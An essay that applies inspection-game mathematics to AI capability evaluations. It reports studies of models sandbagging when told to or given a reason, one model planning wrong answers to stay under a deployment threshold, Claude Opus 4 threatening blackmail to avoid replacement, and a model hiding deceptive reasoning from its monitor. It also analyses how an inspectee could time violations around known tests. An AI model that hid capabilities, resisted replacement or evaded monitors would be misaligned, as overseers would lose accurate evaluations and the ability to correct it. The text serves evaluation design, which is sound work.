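# Inspection games for AI systems that may conceal their capabilities

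## From equipment checks to inspection games

An inspection game is a mathematical model in which an inspector checks whether an inspectee follows agreed rules. The inspector has only enough resources for a partial check, and the inspectee may gain by breaking the rules undetected. Game theorists first studied such situations for arms control treaties, and have since applied the same models to nuclear safeguards, tax audits, pollution controls and ticket checks on trains. A newer application is the testing of AI models for dangerous abilities by developers and public bodies. A model that can recognise a test might perform below its ability on it.

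The situation is a game because the inspectee can plan. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes inspection games from quality control and the prevention of random accidents, where no adversary acts strategically. The random case is simpler, and its solution makes it easy to see what a strategic opponent changes.

### Checking equipment for hidden failures

A hospital's standby generator can break down without anybody noticing, because nobody needs it until the mains fail. The textbook chapter *Inspection Policies* gives this as a typical case, along with missiles that deteriorate in storage. Only a check reveals the failure, but each check costs money, and so does each day the generator stays broken. Barlow, Hunter and Proschan worked out in 1963 when to check, and *Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) calls the resulting policy the most famous in the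 field.

The simplest version assumes that failures arrive at a constant rate, so that an old generator is no likelier to fail tomorrow than a new one. Write c for the cost of a check, k for the cost of each day of undetected failure, μ for the mean time to failure and T for the number of days between checks. About μ/T checks take place before the failure, and they cost cμ/T. The failure then falls somewhere between two checks, on average about halfway, and goes unnoticed for T/2 days at a cost of kT/2. The part of the expected cost that depends on T is therefore roughly

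cμ/T + kT/2.

Short intervals inflate the cost of checking and long ones the cost of delay. Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives k/2 = cμ/T², and so

T = √(2cμ/k).

Suppose a check costs 10, a day of undetected failure costs 20, and the generator runs for 50 days on average before it fails. Then T = √(2 × 10 × 50 / 20) = √50, or about 7.1 days. The chapter also derives the exact condition, e^(T/μ) − 1 − T/μ = c/(kμ), which gives 6.9 days for these numbers. The approximation costs next to nothing, since the expected total is about 148 either way. Even an inspector who checks only half as often as the formula recommends pays only about a quarter more. (The same square root turns up in inventory theory, where it gives the best interval between orders of stock.)

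If the equipment ages, the best intervals shrink over time and the calculation gets harder, but its logic stays the same. Kaio and Osaki list its assumptions: each check is perfect and instantaneous, and it neither wears out nor breaks the equipment. Under these assumptions, checking does not change how failures arise, and a check finds an existing failure with a fixed probability. Both conditions matter well beyond engineering.

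The 1963 model assumes that a check always detects a failure. Kaio and Osaki allow a check to miss a failure (the later literature writes β for this non-detection probability) or to report one that hasn't happened (the false alarm probability, α). In one of their examples, the mean time to failure is again 50 days, a check costs 10, each day a failure goes undetected costs 4, and checks miss one failure in ten but never raise a false alarm. The best policy is to check first after 15.1 days and then every 13.4 days. The square-root formula, which assumes perfect checks, gives an interval of 15.8 days. So the method still works well with mediocre checks, as long as their miss rate stays constant.

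Much informal reasoning about AI tests relies on the same assumption. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) illustrate it with an imaginary coding assistant. They start from even odds that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it prefers to write code with security holes, and suppose that a misaligned assistant does so in 1% of its tasks, whatever the task. The developer runs 1,000 tests and finds nothing. A misaligned assistant would pass all of them with probability 0.99^1000, so the odds of misalignment fall below 1 in 20,000. The arithmetic is correct, but Kovařík and colleagues call the argument naive because it treats the 1% as fixed, like the failure rate of a generator.

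### When the failure can choose its moment

With a check every 7.1 days, a random generator failure goes undetected for half an interval on average, or about 3.5 days. Someone who breaks a rule on purpose and knows the schedule will start just after a check and go undetected for the whole interval. The detection time, from the start of the violation to its discovery, therefore doubles to 7.1 days, and the cost of the delay rises from about 71 to about 141.

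An inspector who anticipates this can shorten the interval. With a delay of T instead of T/2, the expected cost becomes cμ/T + kT plus a constant, and the best interval drops to √(cμ/k), which is 5 days here. This helps somewhat, but the part of the cost that depends on the interval is still about 40% higher than against random failures (200 against 141), and the violation still goes undetected for the full five days.

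Reliability engineers have partly moved in this direction. Keller's paper *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* includes a minimax solution, which guards against the worst case, for equipment whose failure probability is unknown. Avenhaus and Krieger describe the same pessimism in production control, where analysts assume that the machine will fail at the most disastrous time. Analysts make this assumption about machines as a precaution, but an opponent may actually choose the most damaging time to act.

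Kovařík and colleagues collect cases of products that behaved this way. HP printers accepted other makers' ink cartridges during testing and rejected them after a firmware update. The change was programmed to take effect only months later so that fewer people would catch it, much as a violator waits for an inspection to pass.

The Volkswagen diesel emissions scandal shows the failure of the other assumption, that a test has a fixed chance of finding a violation. Software in the cars detected emissions tests and switched to a low-emission mode until they were over. The chance of finding the violation therefore depended on whether the software recognised the test. More frequent tests of the same kind would have produced more clean results without adding any information.

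A machine can cheat on a test without having intentions. In the Volkswagen case, people intended the cheating. Kovařík and colleagues also cite an experiment with digital organisms, which are small self-copying programs. The researchers wanted to keep replication rates down and measured them in particular test episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate fast everywhere except in those episodes. Selection produced this behaviour without anything planning to cheat, but whether cheating is planned hardly matters to the person designing the test.

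### Why neither side can play predictably

Once the inspectee responds to the schedule, the inspector must choose a schedule with that response in mind, and the inspectee must guess what the inspector will do. The smallest model of this gives each side two choices. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, bases it on ticket checks on public transport in Munich. The table below uses his model with an invented fare of 3, fine of 60 and cost of 1.5 per passenger checked. The first number in each cell is the transport company's payoff and the second is the passenger's.

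| | Passenger pays | Passenger dodges the fare |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector checks** | 1.5, −3 | 58.5, −60 |
| **Inspector does not check** | 3, −3 | 0, 0 |

In the bottom left cell, the passenger pays and nobody checks. The passenger would rather dodge and save 3. If passengers dodge, the company would rather check and collect the fine. If the company always checks, the passenger would rather pay 3 than 60. If everybody pays, the company would rather not check and save 1.5, which leads back to the bottom left cell. For every fixed pair of choices, one side would do better by changing its own. This circular pattern characterizes an inspection game. Where it holds, the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can profitably depart alone, is for both sides to use mixed strategies, choosing at random with fixed probabilities, as von Stengel explains in *Recursive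 Inspection Games* (2016).

Each side randomises so that the other is indifferent between its two options. A passenger loses 3 by paying the fare and, on average, 60 times the probability of a check by dodging it. These losses are equal when the company checks one passenger in twenty, which is the fare divided by the fine. If the company checked less often, everybody would dodge, and if it checked more often, nobody would and some checks would be wasted. By the same reasoning, passengers dodge with a probability equal to the cost of a check divided by the fine, here 1 in 40.

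So in equilibrium, the inspection rate depends on the passenger's stakes, and the violation rate depends on the inspector's. Cheaper checks reduce fare dodging but don't change how often the inspector checks, while a higher fine reduces both dodging and checking.

The circle depends on checks costing something. Avenhaus also describes an arms control version in which verification is free and never raises a false alarm. There the inspector can verify every time, and the inspectee complies as long as the chance of missing a violation is small enough relative to the stakes. Once false alarms are possible, steady compliance is no longer an equilibrium of the simple game. Evaluations of AI models are expensive and can raise false alarms, so the circular case applies to them.

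Munich provided a partial test of the model. In equilibrium, fines should exactly cover the cost of the checks, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. According to Avenhaus, the actual figures roughly satisfied the formula for how often to check, so the frequency of checks did not obviously explain the shortfall. One reason he offers is that habitual fare dodgers often recognise the inspectors before a check can take place. Randomised checks are less effective when the people being inspected can anticipate them in this way. Another reason he gives is that the inspectors took too little account of how much passengers differ in when and how often they travel.

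### Origins in arms control

The first serious attempts at such models date from the early 1960s, when the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned game-theoretic studies of inspections. Avenhaus and Krieger think that Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, probably wrote the first genuine inspection game in the open literature. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) considered an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events. Under a ban on nuclear tests, the events would be tremors, each of which might be an earthquake or a hidden explosion, and the inspector cannot investigate them all. Dresher assumed that the other side may tamper with the population of tremors to lower the chance of detection, whereas ordinary sampling theory would treat that population as given.

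*Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) divides what followed into three phases. Until about 1968, researchers concentrated on a test ban and gave little thought to measurement error. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons then brought in statistics, because inspectors had to account for nuclear material with imperfect measurements. From 1985, researchers worked on problems raised by new treaties on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons, and by the perceived failures of the non-proliferation system in Iraq and North Korea. Inspections were still modelled as games after statistics came in. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) presents an inspection as a statistical test whose data the inspectee can manipulate to conceal a violation.

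### Ten checkpoints and three evaluations

Dresher's inspector had fewer inspections than occasions to use them, and so does anyone who evaluates an AI model during training. A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, and the evaluations discussed here mostly test for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems. The evaluator runs the test on a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at one point in its training. The inspector may be the developer's own test team, an outside evaluator or a public body. The inspectee may be the AI system, its developer or both. Developers are included because, as Kovařík and colleagues observe, the impulse to deceive came mostly from humans in past cases of undermined evaluations.

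Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation to hide a capability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) warns that future systems could mislead developers and auditors in this way. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Some models already have this ability and can change their behaviour in response, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press release for an international report chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A model may recognise a test and still do its best, but a model that cannot recognise tests could sandbag only by underperforming in real use as well, which would defeat most reasons for hiding a capability.

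Suppose a developer saves ten evenly spaced checkpoints during a training run. A full evaluation needs experts, computing time and a serious effort to bring out the model's best performance, and the budget covers only three. If capabilities appeared at random, the reliability engineer's answer would work well enough: spread the evaluations evenly, say over checkpoints 4, 7 and 10. A dangerous capability that is equally likely to first appear at any of the ten would then go undiscovered for 1.2 checkpoints on average, provided that the evaluation finds it. But a developer who knew the timetable and wanted to hide the capability could introduce it at checkpoint 1, where it would go undiscovered for three checkpoints. The evaluator can test a saved checkpoint later, but by then the training, and any use of the model inside the company, has gone ahead.

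The model probably has little control over when training gives it a capability, but it may be able to influence whether an evaluation finds that capability. Running more evaluations does not solve this problem. A budget for all ten would remove the developer's choice of timing, but a model that recognised every test and sandbagged on each would still get ten clean results.

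## What an AI system could gain by hiding a capability

An AI system that recognises every test will produce ten clean results only if it also underperforms, and it needs a reason to underperform. In the Munich model, the passenger weighed a fare of 3 against a fine of 60. An evaluator needs similar estimates, even rough ones, of what an AI system would gain by hiding a capability and what it would lose if caught.

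Suppose the model already has a dangerous capability at the checkpoint under test. If it shows the capability, the inspectee bears some cost s, such as retraining, a delayed release or a shutdown. If it hides the capability and the evaluator finds out, the cost is h. The evaluation misses a hidden capability with probability β, so hiding has an expected cost of (1 − β)h, and it pays when

(1 − β)h < s.

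If getting caught is four times as bad for the system as showing the capability openly, hiding benefits the system only when the evaluation misses more than three-quarters of hidden capabilities. If the two are equally bad, hiding benefits the system whenever the evaluation is less than perfect, because getting caught leaves it no worse off than showing the capability would have. A developer who responds to a dangerous capability and to sandbagging with the same retraining therefore gives a model that would rather avoid retraining a reason to hide the capability from any imperfect evaluation.

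### Three kinds of inspectee

Both downsides depend on who is hiding the capability. The model may underperform for reasons of its own. According to *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness* (Chaudhary, 2026), it might do this to avoid shutdown, restrictions on its deployment, or unlearning, which is training that removes a capability. Kovařík and colleagues think such scheming requires a model to have objectives that its developers would not want, to be able to plan strategically, and to understand its situation well enough to know what a test is for.

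The developer may also do the hiding, in which case the model needs no objectives of its own. Taylor and colleagues warn that bad actors may deliberately train models to defeat evaluations of dangerous capabilities (researchers already build such models to try out detection methods). Developers without malicious aims may also be tempted, since a worrying result can delay a release or require expensive safeguards. Companies that cheat on product tests usually want a higher score, as with the smartphones in Kovařík and colleagues' collection that speed up when they detect a common benchmark. On tests of dangerous capabilities, a company would instead want a low score, while still wanting a high one on general benchmarks.

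Finally, a system may hide a capability without anyone intending it to. The digital organisms from the previous section are an example, which *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes more fully. The researcher, Ofria, paused the simulation at every mutation, measured how fast the mutant replicated in an isolated test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed flat for a while and then began to rise. Ofria had been using the same inputs in every test, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they recognised those inputs.

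Ofria then drew the test inputs at random, from the same distribution as in the normal environment. This helped, but the rates kept rising. The organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that speed up replication. An organism that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test, so half of its kind would survive to replicate faster afterwards. In inspection-game terms, the organisms had evolved a mixed strategy. Ofria finally stopped the increase by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

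The same thing can happen in machine learning, because training also keeps whatever scores well. Kovařík and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that researchers trained on human ratings to grasp an object. It instead learned to look to the raters as if it was grasping the object. In another of their cases, OpenAI penalised a reasoning model for signs of deception in its written reasoning, and the model eventually stopped showing them but kept the behaviour. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) raises the possibility that ordinary training from human feedback could similarly teach a model to stop displaying a dangerous skill if displaying it leads to negative feedback.

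A developer who went back to an earlier checkpoint whenever an evaluation found a dangerous capability would be using a version of Ofria's filter. The developer would keep runs with low scores, whether the model lacked the capability or merely failed to show it. With ten checkpoints, the filter would have few variants to select from. Training directly against the evaluation score would provide far more, since training adjusts a model many thousands of times.

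### When a capability arrives and whether it shows

A state that breaks a treaty chooses when to do it, and much of the theory of inspection over time is about making every possible time unattractive. An AI model has little control over when training gives it a capability, but it may be able to choose whether to show it.

The arrival time and the non-detection probability therefore call for different mathematics. An evaluator can treat the arrival time as random, like the failure of the hospital generator. The non-detection probability depends on what the inspectee does, whereas reliability theory treats it as a fixed property of the check.

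Suppose a training run has ten checkpoints, with evaluations at checkpoints 4, 7 and 10. A capability is equally likely to arrive at any checkpoint, and each evaluation after it arrives, or at the same checkpoint, misses it half the time. If the misses are independent chance errors, a capability that arrives by checkpoint 4 has a 1/8 chance of being missed by all three evaluations. The chance of going undetected is 1/4 for a capability that arrives at checkpoints 5 to 7 and 1/2 for one that arrives later. The overall probability that the capability is still undiscovered at the end of training is 0.4/8 + 0.3/4 + 0.3/2, or 27.5%.

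Now suppose instead that the evaluation misses half the time because there is an even chance that the model consistently withholds the capability. A model that withholds at checkpoint 4 will also withhold at 7 and 10, so the capability stays undiscovered with probability 50%. Running an evaluation at all ten checkpoints would cut the risk from chance errors to about 10% but leave the risk from withholding at 50%. An evaluator who measures a test's miss rate on cooperative models and multiplies it by itself for each repetition gets a reassuringly low number that may be of little use for estimating the actual risk.

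The analogy with arms control mostly holds when the inspectee is the developer, because a developer can decide both when to train a capability into the model and whether to disguise it. A public body that inspects companies therefore faces an opponent much like a treaty violator, while a company team testing its own model does not.

Arms control and capability evaluation also differ in what counts as success. Treaty inspectors want compliance, so they succeed if a state gives up a secret weapons programme for fear of discovery, even though they find nothing. An evaluator wants to know what the model can do. If the prospect of testing deters a model from ever showing a capability, the model still has it, but its results look the same as those of a model that lacks it. Some evaluators might accept this if the model were also deterred from showing the capability in real use, but somebody who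 stole the model or trained it further could still bring the capability out.

High scores are therefore more informative than low ones. Kovařík and colleagues point out that when a model recognises a test, the test can establish a lower bound on its abilities but not an upper bound. For example, a model that writes a working exploit has shown that it can, but one that fails to may be unable or unwilling.

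An arms control treaty punishes the violation itself, so a heavier penalty makes violation less attractive. But in the inequality above, a heavier penalty for having a capability raises s and makes hiding more attractive. Only a heavier penalty for hiding, h, makes hiding less attractive. A strict rule that forbids the release of any model above some score may therefore make the scores less reliable, unless the penalty for sandbagging is even stricter.

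### Evidence that models underperform

Whether models actually hide capabilities depends a good deal on what they have been told. Some experiments instruct the model to underperform, some only give it a reason to, and some look for underperformance that nobody prompted.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) recounts two early findings from 2024. Van der Weij and colleagues showed that frontier models can underperform selectively when instructed to, and Meinke and colleagues found that some models underperformed strategically as part of what the 2026 paper calls spontaneous scheming. The first finding is more useful to a dishonest developer, because the models did badly on dangerous subjects but kept their general performance.

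Shanghai AI Lab built on van der Weij's method in 2025. It gave 18 models 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and told them to hit target scores between 0 and 100%. For targets below their normal score, DeepSeek-V3 missed by 11 percentage points on average, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 13. QwQ-32b, an Alibaba model that normally scored 90%, missed by 56 points, so it seems to have mostly ignored the instruction. The lab concludes that models that follow instructions well are easier to make underperform, but its figures support this only loosely. For example, Llama 3.3 70B scored higher than Mistral Small on instruction following (88.5 to 81.7) but missed its targets by 36.5 points, compared with 15 for Mistral.

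*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that when Llama-3-8B, a small model, was instructed to sandbag, it put 58% of its answers on just two of the option letters. This looks more like crude compliance than a plan to hide its knowledge.

More recently, in *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) prompted Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to hide its ability, then gave it ordinary data-analysis questions. In one condition, they also gave it a reason to do so, in a note explaining that the task stood in for dangerous abilities and that a high score would count as a sign that the model could sabotage research. The model never sandbagged in 132 attempts without the note, but did so on 43% of the questions with it.

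The model's written reasoning explains why the sandbagging rate wasn't higher. In half of the attempts with the note, the reasoning expressed doubt that the note was true, and the model then nearly always answered properly. In the 42% where it accepted the note, it sandbagged almost every time. Haroen and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on invented documents that supported the note. The doubts disappeared and the sandbagging rate rose to 96%, while the rate without the note stayed at zero. So the rate was low before fine-tuning because the model often didn't believe the stakes were real, and other artificial tests may understate willingness to sandbag for the same reason. The experiment cannot show where a willingness to hide capabilities would come from, since the prompt supplied it.

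Without the instruction, the effect is much smaller, at least in the older models that Chaudhary tested. Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B each found two files, one with questions on arithmetic, word problems, general knowledge and coding, and one with documentation about the evaluation. One version of the documentation said that low scores would lead to unlearning, and the other said that scores above 50% would. Across the twelve comparisons, the largest fall in accuracy was 4.4 percentage points, for Llama on arithmetic (98.2% to 93.8%). Claude's accuracy never changed by more than 0.6 points. Chaudhary got very large falls only with threats that another model had rewritten over several rounds to make them as effective as possible.

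Kovařík and colleagues reproduce a transcript in which the incentive to hide a capability nearly works. Claude 3.7 read in the documentation that strong results in biology would prevent its deployment. It worked out the right answers and planned to get some wrong to stay below a 50% threshold. It then wrote that this seemed to be a test of whether it would give wrong answers to avoid a consequence, and submitted the correct ones. As with Kimi, suspicion of a test led to honest performance. The evaluator gets honest answers in such cases, but learns only what the model does when it thinks somebody is checking its honesty.

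The largest recent survey has this difficulty throughout. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on 1,052 invented scenarios. One category was "evaluation gaming", which covers any strategic manipulation of performance in safety tests and is broader than sandbagging. A language model acting as judge flagged it in 12.7% of the relevant scenarios for GLM-5 and in 78% for Qwen3-235B. A flag requires only that the answer and reasoning meet enough items on a checklist, so these figures don't measure how often models lowered their scores. Across all the categories, newer models had much lower rates than their predecessors, with an overall rate of 71% for GLM-4.7 and 14% for GLM-5. Kumarage and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the newer models are better aligned or better at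 recognising tests.

There is less evidence on unprompted sandbagging, and most of it comes from developers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that monitoring of the model's internal use found no sandbagging. It did find attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, but these served the user's task rather than an independent goal. These results are mildly reassuring, but ordinary work inside a company gives a model much less reason to look weak than a test of dangerous capabilities does, and monitoring finds only sandbagging that leaves a visible trace.

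Anthropic used a more direct check on an earlier model, according to a system card passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The company sampled 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability evaluations from several versions of the model, two of them only partly trained. Another Claude model graded the transcripts for refusal, deliberate inaccuracy, or any sign that the model had considered either. Including partly trained versions makes sense if a model might start to sandbag midway through training. The check still relies on the transcripts showing signs of sandbagging. Thezvi reports Anthropic's view that a model would be unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it in its reasoning, but doubts that this will remain true.

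### Whether the inspectee needs goals

All this talk of gains and costs seems to assume that a model wants something and goes on wanting it. One can object that current language models have no stable goals, and that an inspection game with such a player is a category mistake. There is something to this. Claude 3.7 adopted a plan to stay below the threshold and dropped it a few sentences later. Kimi needed a prompt before it had anything to hide. In a separate search, Haroen and colleagues placed 13 open-weight models in tests that threatened them with decommissioning, restrictions or trouble for their developer, and gave them a chance to avoid it by misbehaving. A strategic model that recognised the test would have behaved well because somebody was watching. These models did recognise the tests, and most of them either declined to misbehave out of honesty or misbehaved anyway. (The search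 was for models that fake good behaviour, and did not cover deliberate underperformance.)

There is some evidence on the other side. Kovařík and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in a test scenario where Claude Opus 4 believed another model would replace it, it threatened to reveal an extramarital affair in 84% of cases. That is a fairly consistent response to a threat, but a single scenario cannot show that the model would pursue the same aim elsewhere.

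Their main reply avoids the question of goals by arguing that game theory needs only behaviour that looks strategic, however it comes about. Biologists apply it to populations in which no individual deliberates. Some weeds have come to resemble the crops they grow among because farmers pulled out the ones that looked different. The weeds have no plan, but that makes no difference to the farmer. Ofria's organisms are a good example of such behaviour.

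The reply is right in principle that game theory doesn't require intentions, but it does require some regular relation between payoffs and behaviour. Selection produced that relation in the weeds and the organisms by acting on them in the same way over many generations. A developer produces it by training a model to fail. The prompt given to Kimi also produced it, and the model went from never sandbagging to nearly always sandbagging as the penalty for high scores became credible. For a model with no instructions and no such training, the evidence for a regular relation is weak. An evaluator can still use the inequality above to see which incentives would be dangerous, but cannot rely on it to predict how often a particular model will sandbag.

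An inspector can plan for a strategic opponent without being sure of having one, and may lose little by doing so. In the generator example, an inspector who checks every 5 days to guard against a deliberate violation pays only about 6% more than necessary if the failures turn out to be random (150 against 141). Assuming that failures are random when the inspectee is strategic can be much worse if the inspectee can recognise tests, because the evaluator keeps collecting clean results and growing more confident.

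The dispute about goals hardly matters for a public body that inspects companies, because a company has fairly stable interests and the Shanghai results show that some models will lower their scores when instructed to.

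## Spreading a few evaluations over a training run

A company can usually tell when an outside body evaluates its model. If it also knows that the budget covers three full evaluations, it knows how many are left. The inspectee in Dresher's 1962 game has the same knowledge, which changes how an inspector should spread inspections over time.

Suppose an inspector has one inspection to use over two periods. The inspectee gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 1 from a detected one. If the inspector chose the period by tossing a coin, the inspectee would wait, because the second period would be free of inspection half the time, while violating at once would gain nothing on average. The inspector does better to inspect in the first period with probability 1/3. Violating at once then succeeds two times in three, for an expected gain of 1/3. Waiting is also worth 1/3, because the inspectee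 can violate safely in the second period one time in three and refrain otherwise. When the inspectee can count inspections, the inspector should therefore usually, but not always, hold them back.

### The game in general form

Von Stengel extends Dresher's game to an inspectee that may violate several times. There are n periods, m inspections and up to k intended violations. In each period the two sides choose simultaneously, and an inspection catches a violation only if both happen in the same period. The game then ends, and the inspectee pays b times the reward r that it was trying to get. Write v(n, m, k) for the value of the game, meaning the inspector's expected payoff when both sides play as well as they can. The inspectee's payoff is the same number with the opposite sign. The first period then looks like this, with the inspector's payoffs in the cells:

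| | Inspectee complies | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector inspects** | v(n−1, m−1, k) | b·r |
| **Inspector does not inspect** | v(n−1, m, k) | v(n−1, m, k−1) − r |

Three of the four cells lead to a shorter game of the same kind, so one can solve it backwards from the simplest cases. If there are at least as many inspections as periods, the inspector can check every period, so the inspectee complies and the value is 0. If no inspections are left, the inspectee collects a reward in each remaining period until it has carried out its k violations.

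In between, the preferences run in a circle, as in the ticket game, and both sides randomise. Von Stengel's solution uses C(n, i), the number of ways to choose i periods out of n:

s(n, m) = C(n, 0)·b^m + C(n, 1)·b^(m−1) + … + C(n, m)

Probability of inspecting now = s(n−1, m−1) / s(n, m)

For a single intended violation with a reward of 1, the value is

v(n, m, 1) = −C(n−1, m) / s(n, m).

With more violations, the numerator becomes a sum in which the reward for the first violation is multiplied by C(n−1, m), the reward for the second by C(n−2, m), and so on.

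### A schedule for ten checkpoints

Suppose there are ten checkpoints, three evaluations, one intended violation and a penalty equal to the reward, so that b = 1. The violation might be a developer secretly training the model on forbidden material after one checkpoint and removing the effects before the next. Then s(10, 3) = 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176 and s(9, 2) = 1 + 9 + 36 = 46. The evaluator should test checkpoint 1 with probability 46/176, or about 0.26. The value of the game is −84/176, or about −0.48.

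The 0.48 is the developer's expected gain from violating at checkpoint 1, where it succeeds with probability 0.74 and fails with probability 0.26 (0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48). If it waits until the evaluations have run out, it has a 48% chance of finding a free checkpoint and no risk of getting caught. The developer is therefore indifferent between the two, and in equilibrium it violates at checkpoint 1 about 8% of the time.

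The evaluator then updates the plan. If it did not test checkpoint 1, it has three evaluations left for nine checkpoints, and the probability of testing the next one rises to 37/130, or about 0.28. If it did, it has two left, and the probability drops to 9/46, or about 0.20. The developer's prospects are worth 0.43 in the first case and 0.61 in the second, because testing leaves the evaluator with fewer evaluations.

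These probabilities look laborious to apply, but another of von Stengel's expressions for s lets the evaluator run the whole plan as a single lottery before training starts. There are 120 ways to choose three checkpoints out of ten. Give them 176 tickets as follows:

| Checkpoints in the schedule | Schedules | Tickets for each | Total tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not 10 | 84 | 1 | 84 |
| 10 but not 9 | 28 | 2 | 56 |
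| 9 and 10 but not 8 | 7 | 4 | 28 |
| 8, 9 and 10 | 1 | 8 | 8 |

One random ticket then fixes all three dates, which the evaluator must keep secret. Each of the first seven checkpoints has a 26% chance of a test. The chance rises to 28% for checkpoint 8, 36% for checkpoint 9 and 52% for checkpoint 10.

If an evaluator gave every schedule the same chance, each checkpoint would have a 30% chance of being tested. But a developer who counted the evaluations would wait for the third and last one, which would come before checkpoint 10 with probability 70%. Giving late schedules a higher chance lowers this probability to 48%.

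A heavier penalty shifts the evaluations later in the run. If the penalty is nine times the reward, the chance of a test is about 10% at checkpoint 1 but 96% at checkpoint 10, and the developer's expected gain drops to 0.04. The evaluator can test less at the start because even a small risk of being caught now deters an early violation. In the ticket game, a higher fine led to fewer checks, and *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds the same "paradox of penalties" in a game between an AI system that solves problems and an auditor that checks its work. In Dresher's game, the number of inspections is fixed, so the penalty changes only their timing.

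### Why undetected violations do not change the plan

The payoff table assumes that after every period both sides know what the other did. An evaluator who skipped checkpoint 4 normally doesn't know whether the developer committed a violation there, but doesn't need to know.

If the developer intends only one violation, the evaluator can always act as if that violation is still to come. A developer that has already violated undetected will comply from then on, and nothing the evaluator does will make a difference. The remaining evaluations matter only if the developer has not yet violated.

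This argument no longer works when the developer intends several violations, because the next one still matters after the first has succeeded. But the formula for the inspection probability doesn't depend on k, the number of intended violations. A developer planning to violate as often as it can, which is seven times here, therefore faces the same inspection probabilities as one planning a single violation. Its expected gain is 210/176, or about 1.19, compared with 0.48 for a single violation. The algebra shows that the inspection probability is independent of k, but von Stengel looked for an intuitive explanation and did not find one that satisfied him.

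He proved that the inspection probability is independent of k only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward. In his example of a series of thefts of nuclear material, the last theft completes a bomb and is the most valuable, so the penalty for getting caught at it must be correspondingly higher. A rule that imposes the same penalty, blocking the model's release, however far a hidden programme has progressed would not meet this condition. The evaluator's best plan would then depend on how far the developer had already got, which the evaluator does not know.

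The best timing for inspections also depends on what happens after a detection. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, consider a company with truckloads of toxic waste that can dump one in the river each day. An inspector who catches it imposes a fine, and the company carries on. Suppose there are twenty days, twenty truckloads and a single inspection, and legal disposal costs half as much as the fine. The inspector should use the inspection on the first day with probability 1/2. In von Stengel's game, which ends with the first detection, the corresponding probability is 1/21. Ferguson and Melolidakis think von Stengel's version suits arms control better. It also seems the better model for a developer that would face constant scrutiny after one proven deception. The toxic waste version may be closer for a company that pays a fine and continues as before.

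### Announcing the odds

In the equilibrium described so far, the developer sometimes violates while evaluations remain and sometimes gets caught. The inspector would usually prefer compliance even to a successful catch, since a violation means that the inspections failed to deter. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, found that the inspector can get compliance by announcing its inspection probabilities in advance, an approach called inspector leadership. The inspectee has no such option, because it has promised to comply and cannot openly threaten to violate. Von Stengel imagines a roulette wheel, with odds the inspectee can verify, that decides in each period whether to inspect.

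The inspector commits to the same probabilities as before. The inspectee remains indifferent between complying and violating, but now it complies. If it didn't, the inspector could announce a very slightly higher probability and make compliance strictly better. This argument fails without commitment, because an inspector who expected compliance would save the inspection for later, and the inspectee would know it.

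Suppose that the evaluator loses half as much from a caught violation as from an undetected one. By von Stengel's formulas, the evaluator's expected loss over the ten checkpoints is 0.84 without commitment and 0.48 with it, and commitment leaves the developer no worse off. All of the remaining loss comes after the third evaluation, when the developer violates at the next checkpoint if there is one. There is a 48% chance that at least one is left. A developer planning more violations would continue until the run ended.

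The inspector should announce the odds but keep the dates secret. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, simulate a company that reports a figure over twelve rounds, four of which an auditor checks. One of their simulated companies knows the dates of the audits. It reports honestly in those rounds and adds five percentage points in the others, so the auditor never sees a discrepancy. Drawing the four dates at random does not help if the company then learns them. When only the odds are public, the audits do find discrepancies. Burnat and Davidson also try a rule that audits every round after the first suspicious result. Against a company that knows the regular dates, the rule never takes effect, because the regular audits find nothing suspicious. (The companies in the simulation follow fixed rules, so it shows how the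 trick works but not how often real companies use it.)

Whether an AI evaluator could make such a commitment credible is a separate problem. The mathematics assumes that the inspectee believes the odds.

### Missed detections and false alarms

Von Stengel assumes that an inspection in the same period as a violation always catches it. Avenhaus and Krieger solve the case of a single violation that an inspection misses with probability β. If β is not too high, the same formulas apply with the penalty b reduced to b(1 − β) − β when the reward is 1. This is the inspectee's average loss from violating during an inspection.

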